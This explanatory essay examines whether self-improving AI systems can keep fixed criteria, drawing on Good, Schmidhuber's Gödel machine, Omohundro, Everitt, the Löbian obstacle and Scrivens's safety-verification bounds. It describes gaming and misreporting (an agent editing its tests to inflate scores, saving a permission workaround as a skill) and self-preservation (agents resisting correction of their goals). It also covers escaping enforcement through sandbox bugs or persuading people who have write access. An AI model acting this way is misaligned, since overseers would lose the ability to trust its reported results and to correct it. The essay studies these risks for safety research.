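# Can an AI system keep improving while its criteria stay fixed?

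## What is held fixed and what improves

Self-improvement in AI is a process in which a system helps produce a better version of itself. The system may train on answers it wrote, rewrite the program that runs it, or search for better training methods. This requires some way to judge which version is better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines "better" as better according to some evaluator. In nearly all the work it covers, the evaluator is outside the system and stays the same while the system changes. This raises the questions of how far a system can improve under criteria it cannot change, and whether those criteria survive the improvement.

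The statistician I. J. Good discussed both what improves and what stays fixed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpassed every human intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1959, Good had already described machines designing better machines (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The 1965 paper calls the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo observes that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. The condition is odd because docility must stay fixed while capability grows from machine to machine, and because the method of control comes from the machine itself.

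### A coding agent and its hundred tests

A coding agent consists of a language model and its scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Suppose an agent attempts 100 programming problems, each with an automatic test, and passes 40. Its owners let it rewrite its scaffold but forbid it to change the tests. The agent proposes a version that reads the error message before trying again, which passes 55. A later version looks through the rest of the codebase before editing anything and passes 60. The next version changes 30 of the test files to accept any output. It scores 90 but solves the same 60 problems.

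This is a self-improvement loop, in which a system repeatedly proposes changes to itself, a person or procedure judges each one, and accepted changes carry over to the next round. The acceptance test is the step that keeps or rejects a proposal. A criterion is any rule used to judge the system or a change to it. An objective is a criterion on which the system should score as high as possible, here the number of tests passed. A constraint is a criterion the system must meet whatever its score, here the ban on editing tests.

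An invariant is a constraint that must hold before and after every change the system makes to itself. It has to hold after each change because changes persist. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that finds a workaround for a missing permission, earns a high task score with it and saves it as a reusable skill. Later versions then use the workaround on other tasks, and a model trained on those tasks may learn it too. A check of only the first version would miss both the workaround and its spread.

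A criterion is external when the system can alter neither its text nor its enforcement. An instruction in the agent's prompt not to edit the tests is not external, because it works only as long as the agent complies. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents that extend their own software, explains that an agent able to change the evaluator can raise its score without improving, for instance by weakening the statement of a theorem it has to prove. In L3M, therefore, someone other than the optimizer controls the specification and the evaluation criteria. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on a self-improving research agent, describes a stricter arrangement. Each proposal runs in a fresh container that never contains the scoring code, a separate sandbox does the grading, and any self-modification with a suspiciously large gain waits for review. An external criterion can still be flawed,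 however, and two of the operator's own verifiers were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them.

Capability is how well a system solves problems of a stated kind, including problems that nobody trained or selected it on. The score on the 100 tests is only evidence of capability. If the agent writes a lookup table with the expected outputs of all 100 tests, it scores 100 without editing any test but is no better at programming. A held-out test would reveal this, because it evaluates the system on problems that played no part in proposing or selecting changes.

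Researchers already run loops like this. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), an agent starts each iteration with no memory of earlier conversations and reads the same fixed instructions, while its code changes accumulate in a repository. A separate scorer then evaluates the saved program from every iteration on held-out data, and scripts check the starting files for leaked answers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a smaller example, autoresearch, which *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* summarises as three files: one that nobody changes, one with training code that the agent edits, and one with instructions that a human edits. Each experiment lasts five minutes and is judged by one metric, so a single graphics processor can run about 100 experiments overnight. Fortune (2026) quotes Karpathy's claim that agents can improve any metric this way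 if it, or some proxy for it, is reasonably efficient to evaluate. His claim is only about improving metrics, which the test-editing proposal also did.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, write the whole arrangement as one optimization problem. In slightly shortened notation, they look for the scaffold $h$ that solves

$$\max_{h}\ \mathbb{E}[R(h)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(h)] \le B, \qquad G(h, h_0) = 1.$$

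The objective comes before "subject to" and the constraints come after it. $R$ is 1 when an external, read-only verifier accepts the agent's work on a task and 0 when it does not. $C$ is the number of tokens (units of text) the agent uses, and $B$ is the token budget. $G$ is the acceptance test, which equals 1 only if the changed code actually runs and the new scaffold does no worse than the starting scaffold $h_0$ on a set of validation problems. Because the validation problems are used to select changes, they are not strictly a held-out test, so Shah and Kathrotia advise freezing the finished scaffold and testing it on a separate pool of tasks.

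### What can stay frozen

In the formula, several things can stay fixed while $h$ changes, and "bound by fixed criteria" means something different depending on which one is fixed.

A frozen score ranks candidates the same way in every round, but it can reach its maximum. Once the coding agent passes 100 of 100, it may still improve, but its score cannot rise any further. A frozen checker, the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, need not have this limit. One proof checker can judge proofs of every theorem stated in its language, so a system that relies on it can keep working on harder problems as long as someone supplies them. The checker also has to be reliable. Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers highest because they accept no false proof, and put tests and compilers one step lower because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong.

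Limits on behaviour remove some versions of the system from consideration and leave the ranking of the others unchanged. A budget does this too, but it also affects what the objective rewards, sometimes for the worse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which this happens. Applied to 100 tasks with a time limit, the chain starts with a program that solves every task but too slowly to meet the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task and unable to solve another even with unlimited time. After 50 updates, the score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve with unlimited time has fallen from 100 to 50. Every update raised the score, as the acceptance test required, and none violated a rule. An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit would reveal the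 loss.

Model weights and the search procedure (the method that generates proposals) are not criteria, because they aren't used to judge results, but freezing them limits how far the system can improve. With the weights frozen, a better scaffold can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Shah and Kathrotia's diagnosis step reflects this limit. When the tools work properly and every attempt still fails on the substance of the problem, the optimizer proposes no edit. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that the search procedure is almost always a fixed program, and that 69% of 45 surveyed systems improve against a closed target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key.

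Experiments that hold different parts fixed test different things. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) separates comparisons that hold the improver fixed, as in work on the Darwin Gödel Machine (a coding agent that rewrites its own code), from those that hold the evaluator or the curriculum fixed. Holding the improver fixed can show whether the improver got better at improving. Holding the evaluator or curriculum fixed shows whether it helps to let that part adapt. A system that stops improving under a fixed criterion may also have stopped for reasons unrelated to what is held fixed. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) names three limits that people impose on present systems: inefficient learning from small collections of text, a finite stock of human data, and training algorithms that only humans have searched for.

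### A lower maximum, a ceiling and a broken rule

Three claims about fixed criteria are easy to confuse. The first is that a constraint lowers the best score a system can reach. The second is that a criterion stops the system from improving from its current state. The third is that the pressure to improve breaks the criterion.

The claim about the best reachable score is mathematics, provided "lowers" means "cannot raise". Let $X$ be the set of all versions the coding agent could become, $A$ the subset that obeys the ban on editing tests, and $f$ the score. Every member of $A$ is also a member of $X$, so

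$$\max_{x \in A} f(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} f(x).$$

Without the ban, the agent can reach 100 by rewriting every test. The ban might lower the highest possible score to 92, or leave it at 100 if some version can solve every problem without rewriting tests.

We can't tell from this whether the agent will get stuck. It stands at 60. If the best permitted version scores 92, the agent could gain up to 32 points, but how many it gains depends on what it proposes and what the acceptance test allows. Now suppose an honest version that scores 100 exists, but every route to it passes through a version that scores 58. An acceptance test that rejects any drop will keep the agent at 60 permanently, even though the best permitted score is the maximum. Shah and Kathrotia report that searches which keep a single current version often stall in roughly this way, and that some systems instead keep an archive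 of earlier versions to branch from.

Constraints can even improve what a search finds. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which unrestricted recursive search got the highest score on its development tasks, but gained almost nothing on benchmarks of a different kind and more than doubled the tokens used per task. Limiting the size and complexity of edits restored the transfer to new tasks. The inequality above still holds, because it compares the maximum of one function over two sets. A real search rarely finds the maximum, and it optimizes the score on the development tasks, which differs from the function its owners care about.

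Whether pressure breaks the rule is a separate, empirical question. The answer depends more on how hard the permitted improvements are to find and how well the rule is enforced than on the gap between the two maxima. The inequality allows a forbidden version to score higher, but the agent may be unable to reach that version. If the tests sit in read-only storage, the attempt to edit them fails, and the loop carries on from 60. A rule can also break even when following it doesn't lower the maximum score. If an honest version that scores 100 exists but is very hard to find, while editing 30 files takes a minute, a search that takes the first large gain it meets will arrive at the edit.

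"Breaks" also covers two kinds of failure. The test-editing agent violated a constraint. The lookup table and the chain of faster, narrower programs got high scores without violating any constraint, but those scores no longer measured what was intended. Better locks on the test files would prevent the edit but not the other two failures.

### The case for revising the criteria, and the case against

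If a fixed score can stop reflecting its purpose, it seems natural to let the system revise the score. Chen and colleagues reserve the term open-ended recursive self-improvement for systems that change the criteria or machinery of improvement along with themselves. Their argument for such systems, which they call "frame lock-in", is that a loop can have a reliable evaluator, varied proposals and stable training, and still work on an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. The loop's measurements can't reveal this, because they are all based on that objective. Chen and colleagues count at least five separate lines of work in 2026 that let evaluators develop alongside the systems they evaluate, for example by improving a set of unit tests together with the code under test. A related doubt about fixed objectives motivates research on open-ended search, which keeps producing new and varied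 results without one final target.

The coding example illustrates the case against letting the criteria change. If an agent may redefine what counts as a pass, a rise from 60 to 90 can mean 30 more solved problems or 30 easier tests, and telling the two apart requires a fixed standard. Loops with no outside judge also have a poor record. Gong and colleagues add that revising an evaluator based on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots in each round. However, they do not think keeping the evaluator fixed is a cure, because a biased evaluator that never changes will favour the wrong updates just as consistently.

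A system may be able to revise some of its criteria while others stay fixed. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter language model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, it detected that candidates were setting records on its internal development metric while their external scores stayed flat. From then on, it counted a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It finished at 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry. The system was able to correct its internal standard by comparing it with an external one that it could not change. People had chosen that external standard and the space of changes the system could search, and the run did not test whether those choices were good.

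## Whether a self-modifying agent would keep its goal and its limits

A system that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite the criterion used to judge it. Whether it would do so depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. The Gödel machine's design, for example, specifies exactly what test a change must pass.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may replace any part of its own software once it has proved that the replacement is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design. Two programs run side by side. A problem solver interacts with the environment, for example by steering a robot, and may perform poorly at first, while a proof searcher looks for better software.

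The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write into the initial software. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, which inputs count as rewards, what computation costs, what the designers know about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and the initial contents of memory, including the program itself. A final group of axioms defines the utility function, typically

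$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at step $\tau$, $T$ the last step of the machine's life, and $\mu$ the probability distribution that describes the environment. So $u$ is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end. A rewrite happens as follows:

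1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives more time to those with a higher prior probability. A program with prior probability 1/8 may use one step of computing time in phase 3 of the search and 128 steps in phase 10.
2. One of these programs writes a candidate rewrite and a proof about it.
3. A checking routine examines the last line of the proof. It must state that running the rewrite at a given time $t_1$ yields higher utility than leaving the software alone and searching on.
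4. If $t_1$ still lies ahead, the machine waits for it and then hands control to the rewrite, which may replace the searcher as well.

"Searching on" includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows from this. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs a rewrite only when doing so is better than waiting for an alternative. A Gödel machine in the coding agent's place could therefore accept the drop from 60 to 58 on the way to 100, if it could prove that the route was worth the temporary loss.

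The proof requirement also makes the Gödel machine miss useful rewrites that have no proof, or whose proofs are too long to find in the time available. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding a nontrivial property of what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that the theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events, but he concedes that nobody usually knows in advance whether a given problem solver has a provable improvement. Later systems drop the requirement. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept statistical evidence instead, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on test results.

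### Why the utility function stays put

The utility function is stored inside the machine, in memory that the machine can rewrite. It stays fixed because the machine uses it to judge every rewrite, including any rewrite of the function itself. Schmidhuber allows such a change only if the new function is provably better by the old one's criteria. A shorter program that computes the same values in less time could pass. A function that gives every answer the maximum score could not normally pass, because a machine that adopted it would stop earning the rewards that the old function counts. The machine cannot change the inputs that deliver those rewards, which are held in memory that the hardware reserves.

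A self-modifying agent can keep its utility function and still stop improving. In an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, Schmidhuber expects that a Gödel machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The agent can also lose its constraints. Suppose the coding agent were a Gödel machine whose utility function counted passed tests, while the ban on editing tests was a filter elsewhere in its code. The agent would remove the filter if it proved that doing so would increase the number of passed tests. The ban would be as well protected as the objective only if it were part of the utility function, with a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain by editing tests.

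Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made a more general argument that doesn't require a proof searcher. If an agent changes its goal, its future versions will pursue the new goal and probably do less for the present one. The agent judges the change by its present goal, so the change looks bad. He concluded that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's site, gives the example of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goal because it would then play less chess.

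The exceptions are cases where changing the goal serves the present goal better than refusing would. A very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a modified goal that keeps part of the original rather than be destroyed.

### Current or later utility

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent foresees what its changed self will do and judges the result by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens without these assumptions. In the paper's model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function (or policy) for the next step. The agent can make any such choice at any time, which deliberately overstates what real systems can do.

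One of their examples is a chess agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. In this calculation, which uses their definitions but made-up numbers, the agent's good moves earn an average of 0.6 per step. After the switch, it has no reason to prefer good moves, and its moves earn 0.1 per step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, so a constant reward of $c$ per step is worth $c/(1-0.9) = 10c$.

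Everitt and colleagues call an agent hedonistic if it scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Keeping its goal is worth $10 \times 0.6 = 6$ to it. Switching is worth $10 \times 1 = 10$, the highest possible value, so it switches. A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and takes into account how its changed self will play. If it switches, it still makes one good move, and the poor ones begin at the next step:

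$$0.6 + 0.9 \times (10 \times 0.1) = 1.5.$$

Since $1.5 < 6$, the agent keeps its goal. An ignorant agent also uses its present utility function but assumes it will keep playing as it does now, whatever it changes about itself.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps the goal |

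The case of the ignorant agent shows why an earlier proof of goal preservation was weaker than it looked. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. That rule also stops the ignorant agent, which sees a tie, even though it does not know how the switch would affect its play. Everitt and colleagues let agents break ties arbitrarily and still prove that every policy a realistic agent actually adopts remains optimal by the original utility function. Such an agent may speed up its code but will not make a change that lowers its expected utility.

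Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", because the agent by definition maximizes expected utility under its original utility function. The important question is whether a real system meets that definition. The theorem assumes perfect optimization and an agent that knows exactly how each action will modify it.

Even then, the designers may not get what they wanted. The chess agent's utility function counts reward received, and the theorem does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to give a reward of 1 at every step. Under the unchanged utility function, this is worth 10 and honest play is worth 6, so the agent would keep its goal but stop playing real chess.

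Goal preservation can also obstruct the designers. If they wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempt to correct it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

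### Trusting a successor

A realistic agent compares expected values, but one that insists on proof faces a further difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system $T$ and acts only when $T$ proves the action is safe. It considers building a successor that thinks faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that trust here means a formal proof that whatever the successor concludes will be true.

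The agent can't check each of the successor's future proofs, because it can't predict them all. It needs a general argument. The successor acts only on statements that $T$ proves, statements that $T$ proves are true, and therefore its actions are safe. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The middle step of the argument requires $T$ to prove

$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ on which the successor might act. Löb's theorem states that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$ outright. The agent can therefore justify its trust only for conclusions it could already prove itself. Taking $\varphi$ to be "0 = 1" shows how bad a general guarantee would be. The formula then amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent, and a $T$ that proved it would also prove 0 = 1.

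An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that everything $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that reasons in $T_5$ can approve a successor that uses $T_4$. After five handovers, the current agent uses $T_0$ and can't approve a successor by this method. Capability may grow through faster hardware or better search, but each generation can prove less than the one before.

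Another approach replaces proof with probability. An agent can hold beliefs about the probabilities it assigns that are accurate to within a small error, without claiming that all its conclusions are true. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, say this only partly avoids the obstacle. Their own self-improving program relies on approximate trust in its successor over a limited number of simulated steps. That avoids the obstacle but leaves the successor's behavior after those steps unchecked.

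For the Gödel machine, the obstacle makes some improvements harder to approve. Before rewriting itself, the machine must prove a theorem that covers everything the new software will do, including later rewrites based on that software's own proofs. Some changes may avoid this difficulty. Schmidhuber points out that the machine needs to prove only which option is better, not calculate the value of either, so doubling the speed of a subroutine in the searcher may be easy to justify. If the machine can't prove that a successor is trustworthy, it doesn't build it, so the obstacle can prevent improvement but doesn't change the criterion.

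### Rules inside rewritable code

Zhang and colleagues also ask whether a program can protect a safety rule written in its own source code. Their program stores a complete description of itself. In each round it reads its source, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified source, which runs next. They state a theorem that some finite sequence of rewrites can turn any such program into any source code, and that every program before the last is still a working self-improver.

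Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that steps through all possible strings, stored as inert data, until the desired code appears. One more step installs that code. To replace the part that does the modifying, the program first stores the new version as data, then transfers control to it, and only then overwrites the old version.

From this they conclude that no invariant inside the code is unconditionally safe, because some sequence of rewrites changes it. The program's evaluator could reject the change, but the evaluator is also part of the source, so a rewrite can remove it. Unconditional protection requires an enforcement boundary outside the program, in a runtime, in hardware or in an institution, where the program has no write access.

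The theorem proves less than its wording suggests. Zhang and colleagues define a step as the result of running the deterministic evaluator and modifier already stored in the program. A program whose modifier always returns the source unchanged will therefore never reach any other code. The proof avoids this problem by substituting, from the start, the evaluator that accepts everything and the modifier that lists strings. It supports a claim about what rewritable code permits if someone can choose those parts freely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that a real evaluator restricts which paths the system takes.

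We also can't infer a path's probability from its existence. A listing that starts with the empty string goes through about $10^{30}$ strings before it reaches the first 100-bit string, which is roughly a dozen characters of text. At a billion strings per second, that takes about 40 trillion years. A directed search could be far quicker, but its speed depends on what it looks for and what the evaluator accepts. The evaluator must accept the first rewrite that would remove it, and a realistic agent or a Gödel machine would normally reject that rewrite.

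A mistake is the more plausible danger. An axiom may be wrong, the evaluator may misjudge a change, or the hardware may fail. If each rewrite independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling the rule, the chance that at least one of 10,000 rewrites did so would be about 63%. Small error rates matter when changes persist, even if no version of the system ever has a goal that favors dropping the rule.

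The theorem does not apply to limits enforced outside the code, such as read-only storage for the coding agent's tests. Zhang and colleagues call human and institutional oversight the only boundary currently available, but their result does not require this, since by their own account a runtime or a hardware lock would also qualify. The result also does not show that any particular boundary is secure. An agent may leave its own source code alone and exploit a bug in the sandbox, or persuade someone with write access to make the change.

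### Trained networks

A trained neural network has no line of code that contains its utility function. An observer can always invent one. Everitt and colleagues note that, where self-modification is impossible, any policy is optimal for the utility function that awards 1 whenever the latest action follows that policy and 0 otherwise. The theorem about realistic agents assumes that an agent predicts the effects of changes to itself and judges them by a stable goal. An invented function only redescribes the network's behaviour, so it is not evidence that the network does either. Omohundro's argument applies to a network to the extent that it plans in this way, which has to be determined by experiment.

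Ordinary training also differs from self-modification in these models. Everitt and colleagues treat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as one fixed policy, even though its responses change as it learns. Language model training changes the weights without using the model's own preferences to decide which changes to accept. The goal-preservation theorem therefore does not predict that a model's early goals will survive training.

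The Löbian obstacle affects only systems that demand formal proof of a successor's reasoning. A coding agent that adopts a new version because it passed more tests doesn't need such a proof, but the tests may have missed something.

The argument about internal invariants fits language-model agents better. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent's scaffold is ordinary source code, so their framework applies to it directly. They find no established evidence that deployed models can read and control their own weights. A rule in a prompt or script that the agent may edit has no structural protection. A refusal learned in training lies outside the scaffold, so editing the scaffold doesn't remove it, but the edited scaffold may stop calling the model in situations where the model would refuse. An agent with permission to fine-tune its model, or to call a different one, could remove the refusal.

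## How much improvement an acceptance test can let through

An acceptance test that the agent cannot edit can still give wrong results. Suppose the coding agent writes 1,000 new scaffolds, each able to solve half of all problems, and tests each on a different random set of 100. The scores will vary by chance, typically by about 5 points around 50, and the best will probably be about 66. A test that keeps the highest scorer will record a gain of about 16 points where there was none. Requiring stronger evidence makes this error rarer, but it also causes the test to reject more real improvements. How much improvement the test lets through depends on which errors the designers allow and how much the test can measure.

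### Finite risk and endless acceptance

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint by a single author, asks whether a system can keep accepting changes forever while its total risk stays finite. At step $n$, the system proposes a change to its parameters. Let $\delta_n$ be the probability that the test accepts the change if it is unsafe, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ (the true positive rate) the probability that the test accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires

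$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

A test with a constant error rate of 1 in 1,000 fails the first condition, because the sum of its error rates grows without limit. If unsafe proposals keep coming, one will almost certainly get through. An error rate that falls as $1/n^2$ meets the condition, since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ adds up to about 1.64. The second condition excludes tests that stay safe by rejecting nearly everything. It applies to safe changes, whether or not they are improvements.

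The main theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap. Whatever the test measures, any set of readings that safe changes sometimes produce must also sometimes come from unsafe ones. Let $P^+$ be the distribution of readings for safe changes, $P^-$ the distribution for unsafe changes, and $A$ the set of readings that the test accepts. Let $L(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common reading $x$ is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The argument has four steps:

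1. The true positive rate is the share of safe changes that fall in $A$. Weighting unsafe changes by $L$ gives the same number: $\mathrm{TPR} = \int_A L \, dP^-$.
2. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, gives for any $\alpha > 1$

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \Big(\int L^{\alpha}\, dP^-\Big)^{1/\alpha} \delta^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}.$$

3. The first factor depends on how different the two distributions are, and a better-designed test can't change it. Call it $C$, and write $\beta$ for $1 - 1/\alpha$. Then $\mathrm{TPR} \le C\delta^{\beta}$.
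4. Suppose $\delta_n = 1/n^2$ and take $\alpha = 3$, so $\beta = 2/3$. Then $\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C/n^{4/3}$, and these terms add up to about $3.6\,C$ however long the loop runs.

If the readings follow two normal distributions with the same spread and means one standard deviation apart, $C$ is about 2.7. The test would then accept fewer than 10 safe proposals on average, even if one were made at every step forever. The same reasoning applies to every schedule that falls as $1/n^p$ with $p > 1$, provided the integral in step 2 is finite for a large enough $\alpha$.

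The theorem doesn't cover every way of keeping risk finite. If $\delta_n$ falls as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, its sum is finite but step 4 fails, and Scrivens concedes that the best possible classifier may then meet both conditions. It does so for the two normal distributions, although acceptances accumulate very slowly. The theorem also excludes discrete parameters and changes that a test can separate perfectly. The coding agent's ban on editing tests is an example of perfect separation. A script can detect any change by comparing the test files before and after a proposal runs, so enforcing the ban needn't block any permitted improvement.

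### The ceiling for a finite run

Real runs end, so Scrivens also calculates the most that a test can accept in $N$ steps with total risk $B = \sum \delta_n$. Assume again that the readings follow two normal distributions with the same spread, now with means $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The best test sets a threshold, and a threshold that lets through a share $\delta$ of the unsafe changes lets through a share $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Delta)$ of the safe ones. Each extra unit of risk at a step gains less than the one before, so it is best to spread the risk evenly:

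$$U^*(N, B) = N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big).$$

With a million steps and a total risk of 1, each step may carry a risk of one in a million, and $\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6})$ is about $-4.75$. A separation of 1 raises the threshold to $-3.75$. Only about 87 in a million safe changes pass at that threshold, so the test accepts about 87 in the whole run. A separation of 3 raises the threshold to $-1.75$, and about 4% of safe changes pass.

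| Separation $\Delta$ | Safe changes accepted in a million steps, at total risk 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | about 1.6 |
| 1 | about 87 |
| 2 | about 2,900 |
| 3 | about 40,000 |
| 4.75 | about 500,000 |

The result depends heavily on $\Delta$, which depends on what the test measures. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, found separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three simulated robot tasks, but the classifiers worked from the weights of a robot's controller without running it. A test that runs the new version and measures its behavior would probably separate safe from unsafe changes better.

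More evidence also raises the ceiling. If a test takes $k$ independent measurements, each with separation $\Delta$, their combined separation is $\sqrt{k}\,\Delta$. Nine measurements with a separation of 1 raise the ceiling from 87 to 40,000, and 23 raise it to about half a million. This works only if the measurements go wrong for unrelated reasons, so running the same flawed test 23 times adds nothing.

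The ceiling also limits only the number of changes, whatever their size. If the coding agent solves 60 problems and its best permitted version would solve 92, it could reach that score with 32 changes that each add one solved problem, well within a limit of 87. On tasks without a maximum score, a single better training method could improve a system more than thousands of small edits. A system may therefore still become very capable within the number of changes the formula allows at a given level of risk.

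The companion experiments add less support for the theorem than one might expect from their number. Scrivens tried 18 classifiers on a controller with 240 parameters, and all of them failed the two conditions. One, a deep network, classified its training examples perfectly, but over 200 steps its false-acceptance rates added up to 52 and its true-acceptance rates to 66, which is barely better than guessing. However, most of the classifiers kept a roughly constant error rate, and any such classifier fails the first condition whether or not the theorem is true. A more direct test would have tightened the thresholds over time and counted how many safe changes still got through.

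### Verification near a known safe point

Scrivens proposes to escape the limit by accepting only changes that a procedure can prove safe. Take a controller that steers a robot past obstacles on 100 fixed routes and never comes closer to one than $m = 0.326$. Suppose that moving the controller's parameters by a distance $s$ shifts the robot's path by at most $L \cdot s$, where $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is 44.57. Every controller closer to the original than

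$$r = \frac{m}{L} = \frac{0.326}{44.57} \approx 0.0073$$

is then safe on those routes. The acceptance test only has to measure this distance. In the companion experiments, it accepted 500 out of 500 small random changes, and none was unsafe.

Those changes were typically about 0.005 long. Scrivens tested the classifiers with changes about 0.155 long, or 21 times the radius, and the ball test accepted none of that size. Scrivens's comparison of 87 acceptances for a classifier with 500,000 for a verifier is therefore uneven. It assumes that the verifier accepts half of all changes, which happens only when the changes are very small.

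The ball test, like a classifier, is a yes-or-no rule applied to parameters. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe controllers, so the assumption of overlap is false there. A test needs information that separates safe from unsafe changes, and a proof is one way to get it.

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, changing only 147,456 parameters added for fine-tuning. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its value after fine-tuning. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and Scrivens estimates that the test would accept 35% of safe changes. But there was little danger to detect, since the worst of the 50 reduced the safety margin by only 0.05, and 92 of 100 changes outside the ball were also safe. Scrivens capped the ball's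 radius at 2.53, while the certificate would give 97, the reported margin of 16.31 divided by the Lipschitz constant of 0.168. That constant was an estimate from random probes, multiplied by five for safety, and a single unsafe change at a distance below 97 would prove it too small.

One ball allows little movement, so the companion paper chains them. The system moves to a better point inside the ball, a full safety check measures the margin there, and a new ball starts from that point. On a simulated robot arm, ten balls raised the average reward by 4.31 and moved the controller a distance of about 17 times the first radius. Progress was harder with obstacles added. In a representative run, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001, the radius fell from 0.084 to 0.005, and the reward stopped rising after the sixth ball because the search had moved close to the limit, where the method permits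 only tiny steps. In another of the five runs, the test made 6 false acceptances in 400 checks, which a correct margin and Lipschitz constant would have ruled out.

Chaining is also only as reliable as the full check. While fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens used 10 adversarial prompts as the check, and all 42 checkpoints passed. In a second run with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 checkpoints failed, and so did the final model. A check on a sample of prompts can pass an unsafe model, and a certificate that starts from that model doesn't establish safety.

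### When flexibility outgrows the data

Accepted changes can also make a system so flexible that a good score is no longer evidence of learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can't label three points plus, minus, plus, but a polynomial of degree 2 can. In general, a polynomial of degree $d$ can give any labels to $d + 1$ points.

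Suppose the agent has 10 training points and raises the degree of its polynomial whenever that improves the fit. At degree 9, the polynomial can fit the points perfectly even if coin tosses decided their labels, but it would then be right only half the time on new points. Switching to a better optimizer, by contrast, changes only how the agent searches the available polynomials.

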